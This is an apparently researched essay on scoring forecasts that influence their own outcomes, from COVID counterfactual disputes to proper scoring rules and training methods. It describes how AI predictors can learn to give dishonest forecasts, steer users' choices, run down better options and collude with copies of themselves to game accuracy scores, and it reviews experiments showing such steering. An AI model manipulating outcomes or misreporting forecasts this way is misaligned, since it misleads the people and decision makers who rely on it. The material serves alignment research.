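The same problem led to a public argument in Canada. In 2022, Ogden and colleagues used a simulation of individual people to estimate that Canada could have had up to 800,000 Covid-19 deaths without public health measures or vaccines. A letter to the journal accused their article of "circular logic and flawed modelling". Vickers, Hardie and colleagues (2023) then criticized the estimate in an opinion piece, *Counterfactuals of effects of vaccination and public health measures on COVID-19 cases*.

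Vickers and colleagues' best objection is that the simulated Canadians changed their habits in proportion to an index of how strict the official rules were. Without rules, they carried on as normal, however many people were dying. Vickers and colleagues cite research showing that fear of infection changes behaviour quickly, and often before strict rules begin.

They also checked the version of the simulation meant to reproduce what really happened. By April 2022, Canada had reported about 9,000 cases and 98 deaths per 100,000 people, and both numbers fell outside the simulation's 95% ranges. The mismatch in cases is weak evidence against the model, because official counts miss many infections. The mismatch in deaths matters more, since a model that can't reproduce the actual toll is a poor guide to a hypothetical one.

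Vickers and colleagues are less convincing when they point out that 800,000 deaths would be a higher rate than Canada suffered in either world war or the 1918 influenza pandemic, because an unchecked pandemic might well be worse than a war. A stronger objection to the estimate is that 800,000 is about 2% of the population, while Ogden and colleagues described the fatality rate as approaching 1%. Even if every Canadian had caught the virus once, that rate would give about 400,000 deaths. Overwhelmed hospitals, repeat infections or deadlier variants could make up the difference, but then the estimate depends on them. Vickers and colleagues' evidence that effective early treatments existed also has problems, because it includes papers promoting ivermectin, which large trials later found didn't help.

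They conclude that nobody can show whether a counterfactual is right or wrong, "unlike modelling the future—which is testable". That contrast is too simple, because a projection of the future is just as untestable if its condition never comes about. And if counterfactuals were worthless, critics couldn't claim that the measures had achieved little, because that claim also depends on what would have happened in Canada without the measures.

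### Separating caution from rules

A recent German study tried to measure both parts of the response. Schulte, Leithäuser and Mohring (2026), in *Estimating the effect of self-protection on transmission dynamics*, fitted a model to detected cases and intensive-care patients in four German states from February to December 2021. They treated the transmission rate as a product:

transmission = constant × season × rules × self-protection.

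Case numbers alone aren't enough to separate the last two factors, so Schulte and colleagues assumed that the two change in different ways. The factor for rules could jump when a state changed its regulations and stayed constant in between. The factor for self-protection fell smoothly as more Covid-19 patients occupied intensive-care beds, and this relationship was the same all year. German survey data support a link between intensive-care occupancy and people's caution.

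Most of the time, the rules reduced transmission more than self-protection did. But when intensive-care wards were at their fullest, self-protection cut the remaining transmission by a further 68% to 82%, depending on the state. When the researchers removed either factor and reran the model, simulated infections rose to many times the real numbers. They concluded that neither factor would have been enough alone. They also warned that studies that leave out self-protection, including the one by Flaxman and colleagues, can attribute its effects to the rules.

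This is a clear improvement, but the split between the effects of rules and self-protection still depends on the shapes the model assumes for them. If announcing a new rule frightened people into staying at home, the model would count the effect of their fear as an effect of the rule. It would also count anything else that rose and fell with intensive-care occupancy as self-protection.

The run without rules also goes beyond the data, because no state had full intensive-care wards while it had no rules. In Hesse, the fitted curve gives a reduction of about 80% at the highest recorded occupancy. It approaches 99.5% at much higher occupancy, where there are no observations to support it. Schulte and colleagues urge great caution about the exact numbers and call the run without self-protection "purely academic", since it assumes that neither the public nor the government would react to an enormous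 wave.

### Running the original model again

A reconstruction uses a model fitted after the event, so it can't show whether the original projection was any good. To test that, an evaluator needs the original model as it was on the day of the projection. The evaluator replaces the assumed conditions, such as vaccination rates or school closures, with the real ones and changes nothing else. If the model now matches the outcome, the miss came from the assumptions about conditions. Otherwise, at least part of it came from the model. Hausfather and colleagues used division to correct old climate projections for the same purpose.

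Published examples for epidemics only come close to this. In *The impact of long-term non-pharmaceutical interventions*, Childs, Kain and colleagues (2021) returned to a model of Santa Clara County, California, that they had begun building in March 2020. Although they already had a better model, they kept the old one's structure and fitted it to the deaths known at successive dates. The versions fitted between 22 April and 27 May predicted the epidemic accurately through June but missed the rise in cases after officials relaxed the stay-at-home orders.

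Childs and colleagues did not go on to run the old model with data on how people actually behaved that summer. They had one possible source, a daily record of how many mobile phones stayed at home, which had not been used in the model. If the model had produced the summer wave with these data, its only serious error would have been the assumption that people would keep staying at home.

Keeling and Dyson came closer with Omicron. They refitted two versions of their model every five days. Both allowed the public's level of caution to vary from week to week, but one kept Delta's values for everything about the virus except how easily it spread. That version, which was more like the early projections, was still overestimating the peak in mid-January. The other also re-estimated Omicron's severity, length of infection and ability to evade immunity, and from 11 January most of its projections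 captured the peak. So voluntary caution can't explain the whole overestimate. When they removed December's extra caution from the final estimates, the model gave a peak of about 27,000 admissions a day, but this is a reconstruction by the same team with the same kind of model, and it has the weaknesses described above.

A proper re-run is possible only if the modellers archive enough at the start:

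- the exact version of the code, with the software it needs
- every parameter, including its range and where it came from
- the data as they stood that day, since officials later revise them
- each scenario's assumptions in units that someone can measure afterwards
- a rule for turning real events into inputs, such as how much a 30% fall in travel reduces contacts.

The last item is easy to forget, and without it an evaluator can choose the conversion that makes the model look good. An archive should also hold more than results. The *dataset to accompany Managing COVID-19 spread with voluntary public-health measures* (2020), from Kasson and Kamerlin's second Swedish analysis, holds three small files of simulation output. Anyone can compare those with events, but rerunning the model requires the code, which the Swedish team had promised to publish separately. For a language model, the archive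 would also need the exact version, the prompt and any documents it was given, because a later version may have been trained on text that reveals the outcome.

Even a perfect re-run of the model doesn't test whether the original assumptions were reasonable, because it replaces them, or whether the modellers understood how people would react, because the reaction is now an input. And if the evaluator has to infer that reaction from the deaths, the model is bound to match the deaths fairly well.

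Most importantly, a re-run tests a model only against what actually happened. *COVID-19 healthcare demand and mortality in Sweden* describes a different model of the Swedish epidemic, in which a scenario with moderate to strong distancing matched the recorded deaths up to the end of May 2020. Its worst scenario projected 41,000 deaths by 1 September, not counting any caused by a shortage of intensive-care beds. Suppose the model that projected 96,000 deaths by 1 July also matched the real toll once an evaluator gave it data on Swedes' actual contacts. Both models would then pass, but their estimates of how many people would have died if Swedes had been less careful would still differ. An evaluator could find out which was right only in a simulated world, where both branches can be run.

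## What does an accuracy score reward when the forecaster can move the outcome?

In the pandemic disputes, honest forecasters could get bad scores because people reacted to their forecasts. The same reaction can give forecasters a reason to be dishonest. Even under a proper scoring rule, a number they know to be wrong may have a better expected score than the correct one.

Suppose drivers fill their tanks when they hear that petrol may run short, which makes a shortage more likely. After a forecast F appears in the news, the chance of a shortage is

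P = 0.2 + 0.5F.

The only correct forecast is 40%, because the chance of a shortage is then 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. Its expected Brier score is 0.24. A forecast of 0% is wrong, since there will still be a shortage 20% of the time. But its expected score is 0.20, which is better.

### Why the wrong forecast scores better

As before, the expected Brier score is the forecaster's squared error plus the unpredictability of the event:

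(F − P)² + P(1 − P).

A weather forecaster can only reduce the error, but the petrol forecaster can also change how unpredictable the event is. Unpredictability is highest when an event has a 50% chance of happening and zero when it is certain or impossible.

| Forecast | Chance of a shortage | Error | Unpredictability | Expected Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 20% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
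| 20% | 30% | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 40% | 40% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 60% | 50% | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 100% | 70% | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

The score's two parts, error and unpredictability, always add up to 0.2 + 0.1F here, so the lowest forecast F gets the best score. A small lie adds very little error because the error is squared. Announcing 39% instead of 40% adds only 0.000025 to the error and reduces the unpredictability by about 0.001.

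Here the dishonest forecast happens to benefit drivers, who get fewer shortages. But if the formula were P = 0.3 + 0.5F, the correct forecast would be 60%, and the forecaster would score best by announcing 100%, which would raise the chance of a shortage to 80%. The score improves as the event becomes more predictable, whether or not anyone wants it to happen.

Self-defeating forecasts can create the same incentive, though often a weaker one. In the hospital example with a smooth city response, the correct forecast is about 37% and the best-scoring forecast is about 40%, which improves the expected score only from 0.233 to 0.231. The true chance falls as the forecast rises, so the error grows quickly. In the petrol example, the true chance moves in the same direction as the forecast, which keeps the error small.

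### How far from the truth the best-scoring forecast can be

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every strictly proper scoring rule can give an incorrect forecast a better expected score than the correct one when the forecast affects the outcome. For any such rule and any probability strictly between 0% and 100%, the outcome's probability can respond gradually to the forecast in a way that makes the chosen probability the only correct forecast but gives some other forecast a better expected score.

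They also showed that, for a smooth reaction drawn at random from a broad family, the best-scoring forecast has zero probability of being correct, leaving aside forecasts of exactly 0% or 100%. For the Brier score and a yes-or-no event, there are two exceptions. One is a correct forecast of exactly 50%, where the event is least predictable and a small change in its probability hardly affects its predictability. The other is a reaction that is flat around the correct forecast, so that slightly different forecasts lead to the same outcome.

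The size of the lie depends on the forecaster's influence. Let L be the steepest slope of the reaction, meaning the most that the true probability moves for each point added to the forecast. For a yes-or-no event, the bound that Oesterheld and colleagues derived for the Brier score becomes

|F − P| ≤ L × |F − 0.5|.

In the petrol example L is 0.5, so the best-scoring forecast can be off by at most 25 points, and it is off by 20. If L were 0.02, the error could not exceed one point, so forecasters with little influence have little reason to lie.

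However, a forecast with a small error can still be far from the correct one. In an appendix, Oesterheld and colleagues consider a case where the event's probability P closely follows the forecast F up to 80%: P = 0.024 + 0.97F for forecasts up to 80%, and P = 0.8 above that. The only correct forecast is 80%, with an expected score of 0.16. Announcing 0% has an expected score of 0.024, and the event then happens 2.4% of the time. A calibration check would show an error of only 2.4 percentage points for the 0% forecasts, even though the event would have happened 80% of the time if the published forecast had been 80%.

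Oesterheld and colleagues also calculated the best-scoring forecasts for simulated reactions. For yes-or-no events with linear reactions, the largest errors matched the bound for slopes up to 0.5. For steeper slopes the errors shrank, because the outcome followed the forecast more closely. For events with five possible outcomes, they generated reactions at random and got results for 948 of them. The average straight-line distance between the forecast and true probabilities was 0.10, which is about the error from overstating one outcome by seven percentage points and understating another by seven. These calculations assume the forecaster knows exactly how the outcome will react to the forecast. A real forecaster would have to guess, and the study did not measure the reactions of a real public.

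Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, studied two ways a probability can react to a forecast and added audits that penalise forecasters for departing from the original probability. In the "drift" model, the probability moves part of the way towards the forecast. The petrol example fits this model if the original chance was 40% and the forecast moves it halfway. Forecasters score best here by exaggerating, so their forecasts are too high for events above 50% and too low for events below it. In the "reversion" model, extreme forecasts push the probability back towards 50%. This can happen when a candidate's supporters stay at home because victory looks certain. The best-scoring forecasts then err in the opposite direction.

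Chan proved that in both models no strictly proper rule makes the original probability the best report, unless that probability is 0%, 50% or 100%. Larger penalties reduce the distortion but don't remove it. If the petrol forecaster expected a penalty of half the squared gap between its report and 40%, the best report would rise from 0% to 30%. We can conclude less about honesty from the result for reversion, because publishing a forecast in that model usually changes the true probability.

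### Running down the better option

Giving a separate forecast for each action can ensure that a correct forecast exists, as in the lockdown example, but the correct forecast may not get the best score. Boeken and colleagues show this with a case adapted from a 2010 paper by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, retold here with products. A company can launch either a lamp, which has a 50% chance of succeeding, or a kettle, which has a 25% chance. It asks for a forecast of each product's chance of success and launches the product with the higher forecast.

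| | Forecast for the lamp | Forecast for the kettle | Product launched | Expected Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest report | 50% | 25% | Lamp | 0.25 |
| Dishonest report | 20% | 25% | Kettle | 0.19 |

By understating the lamp's chances, the forecaster gets an easier event to predict and a better score, but halves the company's chance of success. The lie doesn't hurt the forecaster's score because nobody launches the lamp, so the 20% is never compared with an outcome. If this happened in many companies, the kettle forecasts would be perfectly calibrated, and an evaluator who looked only at the launched products would conclude that the forecaster was excellent.

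Overstating the kettle's chances would not improve the forecaster's score. To get the kettle launched, the forecaster would have to put its chances above 50%, and the score would then include an error of more than 25 points, which cancels the whole gain from having an easier event to predict. So in this case the forecaster can improve its score only by lying about the action that the company rejects.

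Othman and Sandholm also proved a more general result. When a single forecaster advises a decision maker who always takes the action that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee that the decision maker chooses the best action. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) starts from this result. A rule could instead give higher scores for outcomes the decision maker wants, but someone would then have to specify those preferences.

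In the lamp example the forecast for the launched product was at least true. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scores can't guarantee even this. By an ordinary score they mean one that uses only the outcome and the forecast for the action taken. Their theorem has three conditions:

- Once the action is known, the forecast makes no further difference to the outcome.
- Either the forecast completely determines the action, or every action keeps some chance of being taken whatever the forecast. Apart from that, the decision maker may react in any way.
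- The score gives a wrong forecast of some easy event a better expected result than a perfect forecast of some harder one.

The Brier score meets the last condition, and an investment decision shows how the failure happens. An investor can back a shop, which has a 50% chance of paying off, or an oil well, which has a 5% chance but would pay far more. The investor backs the well if its forecast is at least 10%, and otherwise backs the shop. An honest forecaster reports 5% for the well, so the investor backs the shop and the expected score is 0.25. A forecaster who reports 10% leads the investor to back the well and gets a better expected score, 0.05, even though that forecast is twice the true chance.

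The theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty that covers every decision maker of the kinds described. A score may still encourage honesty when the decision maker uses a particular, known method, and scoring methods that use more information can avoid the result. But someone who publishes forecasts for an unknown audience can't assume that a proper score will keep the forecaster honest.

### Whether training passes the incentive on

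All these proofs are about a forecaster that knows how people will react and chooses the report with the best expected score. An AI predictor doesn't necessarily work like that, because what it learns depends on how its developers use the score.

Many AI predictors learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers in the direction that would have reduced its error. In an AI Alignment Forum post, Treutlein and Hudson, who also worked on the paper by Oesterheld and colleagues, show that the result depends on whether this calculation treats the outcome as fixed. If it does, which they describe as a "stop-gradient" in front of the outcome, the adjustments have the same effect as retraining on recent data, and the petrol forecast settles at the correct 40%. If the calculation also includes the forecast's effect on the outcome, the expected score is 0.2 + 0.1F, and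 every adjustment lowers the forecast until it reaches 0%.

The main ways of training and selecting a predictor compare as follows:

| What the score is used for | Result in the petrol example |
| --- | --- |
| Adjusting the model on past events that it couldn't affect | Influence brings no gain |
| Adjusting the model on outcomes of its own forecasts, with each outcome treated as fixed | Settles at 40% |
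| Trying different published forecasts and reinforcing those with the best scores | Moves to 0% |
| Choosing between models, each judged on the outcomes of its own forecasts | A model that says 0% beats one that says 40% |

Training on past data looks safest, but it can't by itself rule out a model that steers outcomes. A model can't improve its score on last year's shortages by influencing them. As long as the questions have already been settled, this is also true of reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned a good score. But Treutlein and Hudson warn that on new questions a model may pursue a different goal from the one its training rewarded. Hudson gives two ways a steering model could emerge, though neither has to happen. A model trained only on history might generalise badly once it knows that it can affect events, and a model that compares possible answers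 by their expected scores might notice that some of them change the outcome.

Training on the outcomes of published forecasts is dangerous when the method compares the average scores of different forecasts, because those averages include each forecast's effect on events. It is less dangerous when the method treats each outcome as fixed, whatever the forecast. Treutlein and Hudson identify several methods that make the dangerous comparison, including policy gradients (a common form of reinforcement learning) and models that learn to estimate the score each possible forecast will receive.

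The forecast that scores best also depends on how much influence the forecaster has. Treutlein and Hudson analyse a simplified prediction market in which the public reacts to a weighted average of many traders' forecasts. If the public reacted to that average as drivers do in the petrol example, a trader with 1% of the weight would do best with a forecast within a quarter of a percentage point of the true chance. This is reassuring for a crowd of independent forecasters, but less so for a single AI model that millions of people consult, since its many identical answers would together carry a large weight.

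### When a leaderboard does the selecting

Choosing between models by their scores can bring the incentive back even if no single model learns to influence anything. Suppose a developer releases one petrol predictor in each of two similar countries. The first always says 40% and averages 0.24, while the second always says 0% and averages 0.20. If the developer keeps the predictor with the better score, it will keep the second, which misleads drivers.

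On a shared leaderboard, an influential model gains no advantage over an honest rival, because it makes the event easier to predict for everyone. If both models answer the same questions and drivers hear only the 0% forecast, shortages happen 20% of the time for both. Both models then have an expected score of 0.20, and a third model that says 20% beats them with 0.16. A leaderboard rewards influence mainly when models face different outcomes, for example when each hospital reports the accuracy of its own risk model.

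In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose to exclude this kind of selection by training a predictor on fixed data and choosing between its saved versions only by measures calculated from those data. They argue that choosing the version with the smallest error after release would create pressure to steer the world. The predictor may still forecast the effects of publishing an answer, provided those effects never count for or against it in training.

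The proposal allows later outcomes to enter the data for a new training run as ordinary observations. That seems reasonable, because learning from outcomes isn't the same as being selected for causing them. But that distinction would be hard to enforce in a competitive industry. If customers prefer the predictor with the best record and its developer builds the next version on it, the predictor has been selected for its record, including any outcomes it caused. Hudson also lists economic competition among the ways steering could arise. Bengio and colleagues offer a design and a mathematical argument for its safety, but the argument rests on several assumptions and they have not tested the design on a working system.

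### What trained models have done

Experiments confirm that selection can have this effect, at least in small artificial settings. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) gave models two random numbers to predict. Both averaged zero, so the best prediction for each was zero. But if a model predicted more than 0.5 for one of the numbers, the other stopped varying on the next round and became easy to predict. A model could give up some accuracy now to gain more later.

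Models trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never took this opportunity. Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which runs many models side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the models often learned to make the false prediction, although the measure of error had not changed. More frequent replacement also made this more likely.

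Ordinary training wasn't always safe either. In another test, a model could choose an action that lowered its immediate reward but raised its reward in the next round, although its training was supposed to make it maximize only immediate reward. With Q-learning and no selection between models, it kept choosing that action about 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. Because the model usually repeated its previous choice, the action appeared to lead to high rewards that actually came from the round before.

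Krueger and colleagues could mostly prevent the behaviour by rotating the models between copies of the environment, so that the benefit of one model's influence went to another. But this didn't work well in their more complicated test, a simulated news service in which a model predicted which articles users would click. Showing users a topic made them more interested in it. Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner and changed users' interests faster and further. Recommendations changed users by design in this simulation, so the experiment shows only that selection can strengthen such an effect.

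Hudson tested the decision problem more directly. Models predicted which of eight outcomes would follow from each of eight actions, and a simulated user relied on the predictions to choose an action. Training included the effect of the predictions on that choice. The models became very accurate about the actions the user chose, but their accuracy across all eight actions dropped sharply after an early improvement. The user's results stopped improving earlier and at a lower level than they did with a training method designed to remove the incentive to steer the user's choice. The steering also reinforced itself, because the worse the prediction for an action was, the more the model gained by steering the user away from it.

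Models that had already learned to steer did so less after Hudson stopped the training calculation from including their effect on the user's choice. This supports the stop-gradient analysis. But Hudson added the incentive deliberately, so the experiment can't show how often it would arise by accident. Neither Hudson nor Krueger and colleagues tested a language model that forecasts real events.

In practice, an evaluator could easily mistake other changes for steering. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026), 201 people played five rounds of a game against what they believed was an AI system that predicted their choices. In each round they could take one box or two, and one of the boxes contained money only if the system had predicted that they would take that box alone. The system actually predicted nothing. It always announced the same choice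 for some players and the opposite choice for the rest.

Its accuracy still rose from 50.7% to 59.2% over the five rounds. Most of the rise came from players for whom the system always predicted two boxes, because more and more of them took both. The system had no score to improve and never changed a prediction. An evaluator with only the accuracy figures might have concluded that it was learning to predict people, or to manipulate them. To find out whether a real predictor has learned to steer outcomes, an evaluator would need to compare the forecasts it makes when it can affect the outcome with those it makes when it can't.

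## Which scoring methods restore the incentive to be honest?

Researchers have proposed at least five scoring methods that stop a forecaster from gaining by influencing events. Depending on the method, the evaluator has to make some decisions at random, quantify what the decision maker wants, collect several similar cases, find a rival forecaster, or keep some forecasts secret. A hospital that makes thousands of similar forecasts can often meet one of these requirements, while a government that receives a single pandemic warning can meet very few of them.

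### Leaving some decisions to chance

In the lamp and kettle example, nobody could check the false forecast for the lamp. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011), in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, solve this by giving every action some chance of happening and dividing the forecaster's score by that chance:

score = s(forecast for the action taken, outcome) / φ,

where s is an ordinary proper score, such as the Brier score, and φ is the probability with which the decision maker chose the action.

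Suppose the company launches the product with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other product 10% of the time. The forecast for the less favoured product is scored only one time in ten, so its score is multiplied by ten when that happens. On average, each forecast then contributes as much to the total score as it would if the company always launched both products. The honest report (50% for the lamp and 25% for the kettle) has an expected score of 0.25 + 0.19 = 0.44. Understating the lamp's chance as 20% still gets the kettle launched most of the time, but it worsens the expected score to 0.53.

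*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) compares the decision maker to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question in each exam. Students will neglect the questions that the assistant rarely marks, unless every question has some chance of being marked and those less likely to be marked count for more.

Making some decisions at random doesn't restore the incentive to be honest unless the scores are also weighted. In an example adapted from Boeken and colleagues, the company decides a third of its launches by coin toss. Otherwise, it launches the kettle only if the lamp's forecast is at most 40% and the kettle's is at least 40%. With ordinary Brier scores, where lower is better, a false forecast of 40% for both products has an expected score of 0.22, while the honest forecast has 0.24. With the weights, the honest forecast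 has 0.44 and the false one 0.47.

Chen and colleagues also proved that a scoring rule can make honesty the single best choice only if every action has some chance of being taken. If two experts disagree only about an action that the decision maker will certainly not take, any given report has the same expected score for both of them, so no rule can make honesty the single best choice for each.

The weights make scores vary widely when an action is rare. The table shows this for an honest forecaster in the product example, whose expected score is 0.44 in every row. The last column gives the number of launches needed to reduce the standard error (the typical gap between the average score and its expected value) to 0.05.

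| Chance of launching the kettle | Score if the company launches the kettle and it succeeds | Launches needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.1 | 40 |
| 10% | 5.6 | 280 |
| 1% | 56 | 3,200 |
| 0.1% | 563 | 33,000 |

If the scores determine payments, the decision maker's possible loss grows without limit as the chance of choosing an action approaches zero. Chen and colleagues therefore set a minimum chance for each action, equal to its largest unweighted payment divided by the budget. If that payment is $1,000 and the budget is $50,000, the action needs at least a 2% chance of being chosen.

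The decision maker also has to take bad actions sometimes. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a project manager would sometimes have to hire the slower of two developers, which they call "simply not credible behavior". Their later paper relaxes the requirement slightly by letting the decision maker read the forecasts before setting the probabilities, provided the forecasters believe that every action will still have some chance of being chosen. Hudson objects that people may not know the exact probabilities with which they choose. An evaluator could try to estimate them, but Boeken and colleagues say it is unclear whether any estimate would give weighted scores that are right on average.

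*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes scoring forecasts of an observable stand-in for each action's consequences, so that the decision maker never has to take a worse action on purpose. The method is limited by how well the stand-in reflects those consequences.

### Paying for results

A forecaster with a stake in the decision maker's success has no reason to recommend a worse action because it is easier to predict. *Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2020) studies payments that give the forecaster such a stake. Suppose the investor can back either a shop with a 50% chance of earning $2 million or an oil well with a 5% chance of earning $10 million. On average, the shop earns $1 million and the well $500,000. A forecaster who receives 1% of the profit can expect $10,000 after an honest report, but only $5,000 after exaggerating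 the well's chance to 10%, the lie that the plain Brier score rewarded.

However, a fixed share doesn't reward accuracy. A forecaster who gives the shop a 90% chance and the well 1% can also expect $10,000, because the investor still backs the shop.

Oesterheld and Conitzer improve on this by selling the forecaster shares at rising prices. Suppose each share pays $1 for every million dollars of profit, and the first share costs one cent, the second two cents, and so on. A forecaster who recommends the shop stops buying at about 100 shares, because any further share would cost more than its expected value of $1. The number of shares bought shows how much profit the forecaster expects. The forecaster gains about $50 on average by recommending the shop and about $12 by recommending the well, so the honest recommendation is still best.

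They also proved that such a rule can't give the forecaster a strict incentive to be truthful about anything else in the outcome, such as the chance of earning nothing. A reward for accuracy about other details would favour actions whose details are easy to predict.

Boeken and colleagues get round this limit by assuming that the evaluator knows something in advance, namely a minimum difference Δ between the expected results of any two actions. With results and accuracy both on a scale from 0 to 1, their score is

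result + Δ × accuracy.

Accuracy here can be 1 minus the Brier score, so higher is better. If $10 million counts as 1, the shop's expected result is 0.10 and the well's is 0.05, so Δ must be below 0.05.

| Forecasts for shop and well | Investor backs | Expected score if Δ = 0.04 | Expected score if Δ = 0.30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% and 5% (honest) | Shop | 0.130 | 0.325 |
| 90% and 5% | Shop | 0.124 | 0.277 |
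| 50% and 10% | Well | 0.088 | 0.335 |

Honest forecasts score best when the accuracy term is small, but when it is large, the forecaster scores best by sending the investor to the well. To choose Δ safely, the evaluator has to know roughly how much the actions differ, which is part of what the forecaster was supposed to find out. Boeken and colleagues suggest that this requirement may be reasonable for a "high-risk, high-reward" action, such as a risky operation. Accurate forecasts for the rejected action still add nothing to the score.

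Expressing the result as a number can be harder still. An investor can use profit, but a government would need to weigh deaths against closed schools and lost jobs. Hudson adds that the method can fail if the outcome changes what the decision maker wants or their ability to report it.

Oesterheld and Conitzer show that when a decision maker consults several experts, none of them can be allowed to profit from the project's failure, so they can't bet against it. The decision maker also can't generally pay experts according to how much their information changed the plan, so an expert with nothing useful to add may still collect a reward.

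Paying forecasters by results works better as an incentive than as a measure of accuracy. An excellent forecaster whose client has only bad options will earn less than a careless one whose client would do well with almost any choice.

### Scoring only the error

Boeken and colleagues propose scoring only the squared-error part of the expected Brier score, which they call the divergence, and leaving out the part due to the event's unpredictability. In the petrol example, the false forecast of 0% then scores 0.04, worse than the 0 scored by the correct forecast of 40%.

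The evaluator can't observe the true probability, but can estimate the squared error from several cases with the same forecast and the same action. If there are n cases, f is the forecast and p̂ is the share of cases in which the event happened, the estimate is

(p̂ − f)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1).

Chance moves p̂ away from the true probability, which makes the squared gap too large on average. The subtraction removes this average excess, so the estimate is unbiased. When there are several actions, the evaluator calculates the estimate for each and averages them, weighting each by its number of cases.

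With two cases, the formula reduces to the product of the two misses:

(Y₁ − f)(Y₂ − f),

where each Y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If the forecast is wrong, both misses tend to lean the same way, and their product is positive on average. Luck is independent in the two cases, so it cancels out. Here are the possible scores if the petrol forecaster publishes the same forecast in two similar countries:

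| Countries with a shortage | Score for forecasting 40% | How often | Score for forecasting 0% | How often |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0.16 | 36% | 0 | 64% |
| One | −0.24 | 48% | 0 | 32% |
| Both | 0.36 | 16% | 1 | 4% |
| Average | 0 | | 0.04 | |

The evaluator needs at least two comparable cases for each action that occurs. With only one, the formula divides by zero.

Two cases are enough for honesty to earn the best score on average, but far too few to judge a forecast fairly. The false forecast in the table gets a perfect score of zero in 96% of pairs, while the correct one scores worse than zero in just over half. Boeken and colleagues simulated samples of 2 to 46 cases and found that their estimate was right on average, while a simpler version without the correction was biased in small samples.

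The cases also have to be comparable. Suppose a predictor forecasts 40% for two countries whose real risks are 10% and 70%. It is wrong by 30 percentage points in each, but in opposite directions, so its expected score is −0.3 × 0.3 = −0.09, which is better than the zero expected from a perfect forecaster. Cases affected by the same chance events, such as neighbouring countries in one pandemic, also distort the score because the effects of chance no longer cancel out.

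Like a calibration check, the divergence does not reward a model for distinguishing between cases. If a hospital model predicts the average risk for every patient, its measured error is zero unless the evaluator first divides the patients into groups.

The divergence doesn't prevent every kind of steering either. A forecaster who gives the lamp a falsely poor forecast and the kettle the correct 25% has zero error for the product launched, the same as an honest forecaster. The lie no longer earns a better score, but it isn't penalized.

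### Setting forecasters against each other

Hudson scores each of two or more competing forecasters on its accuracy minus the average accuracy of its rivals, so the scores always add up to zero. Steering towards a predictable action no longer helps a forecaster, because its rivals benefit equally, as they would on a shared leaderboard.

The decision maker also has to combine the forecasts suitably. In the main version, they take the most favourable forecast anyone has given for each action, then pick the action that looks best. Here is how this works for the lamp and the kettle. The lead is how much better the first forecaster's expected Brier score is than the second's.

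| First forecaster (lamp, kettle) | Second forecaster (lamp, kettle) | Product launched | First forecaster's lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50%, 25% | 50%, 25% | Lamp | 0 |
| 20%, 25% | 50%, 25% | Lamp | −0.09 |
| 50%, 60% | 50%, 25% | Kettle | −0.12 |
| 20%, 25% | 20%, 25% | Kettle | 0 |

If both forecasters understate the lamp's chances, as in the bottom row, the company launches the kettle and they tie. But either could report the honest 50% instead, get the lamp launched and win by 0.09.

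Hudson proved the general result for two or more forecasters who all know the true probabilities. Honest reporting by all of them is an equilibrium, meaning that no forecaster can gain by changing only its own report. In every equilibrium, the decision maker takes the best action and receives correct forecasts for it. A further theorem shows that, among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules of this form can achieve this. The method does not require random decisions, a numerical value for each outcome, or repeated cases.

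Forecasters gain nothing by lying about a rejected action, though moderate errors may go unpenalized. A very large error is risky, because a rival could get that action chosen and outscore them. Hudson also describes a stricter version in which the decision maker takes an action that the forecasters disagree about, if there is one. This makes honesty strictly best for every action, but only if everyone knows the exact truth. Even slight errors would create disagreements about every action, and the choice would become random.

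In the experiment with eight actions described earlier, zero-sum scoring was the training method that kept models from steering the simulated user. Hudson tried two versions. In one, a model competed against a copy that made identical predictions. In the other, random changes inside the model produced two slightly different predictions, which competed with each other. With both versions, the models became more accurate across all eight actions, and the user's results kept improving.

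The version with two different predictions also worked best on models that had already learned to steer, reducing the steering faster and further than training that ignored the model's effect on the user's choice. The main findings held when Hudson used the Brier score, averaged the predictions or added more competitors. All of these experiments used an artificial world with randomly generated probabilities.

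The weakest assumption is that all the forecasters know the same things. Suppose both forecasters know the lamp's chance is 50%, but the first knows the kettle's is 35% while the second believes it is 10%. If both are honest, the company launches the lamp and they tie. If the first says 51% for the kettle, the company launches the kettle, and the first wins by about 0.04 because its forecast is 16 points too high while its rival's is 25 points too low. The better-informed forecaster can therefore gain by steering the company towards the product it knows more about. The slightly different predictions in the experiment didn't lead to dishonesty, but a large gap in knowledge is a harder test.

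Two copies of one AI model have nearly the same information, but they also make the same mistakes. If both are badly wrong in the same way, they both score zero, just as two perfect forecasters would. The evaluator would also need an ordinary accuracy score to tell these cases apart.

Collusion is another weakness, because the theorem covers only one forecaster changing its report at a time. Two forecasters who agree to run down the lamp each score zero, the same as if both were honest, so colluding doesn't lower their scores. Each could score higher by breaking the agreement, but near-identical copies of a model might be less likely to do so than human rivals. Hudson discusses coalitions only as a help to honesty. If the decision maker averages three or more forecasts, one honest forecaster may be unable to correct the average, but several working together can.

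### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody read

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) discusses the risk that an Oracle, a powerful AI that is only allowed to answer questions, might still manipulate people through its answers. It proposes a "counterfactual Oracle" that chooses each answer as if nobody would ever read it.

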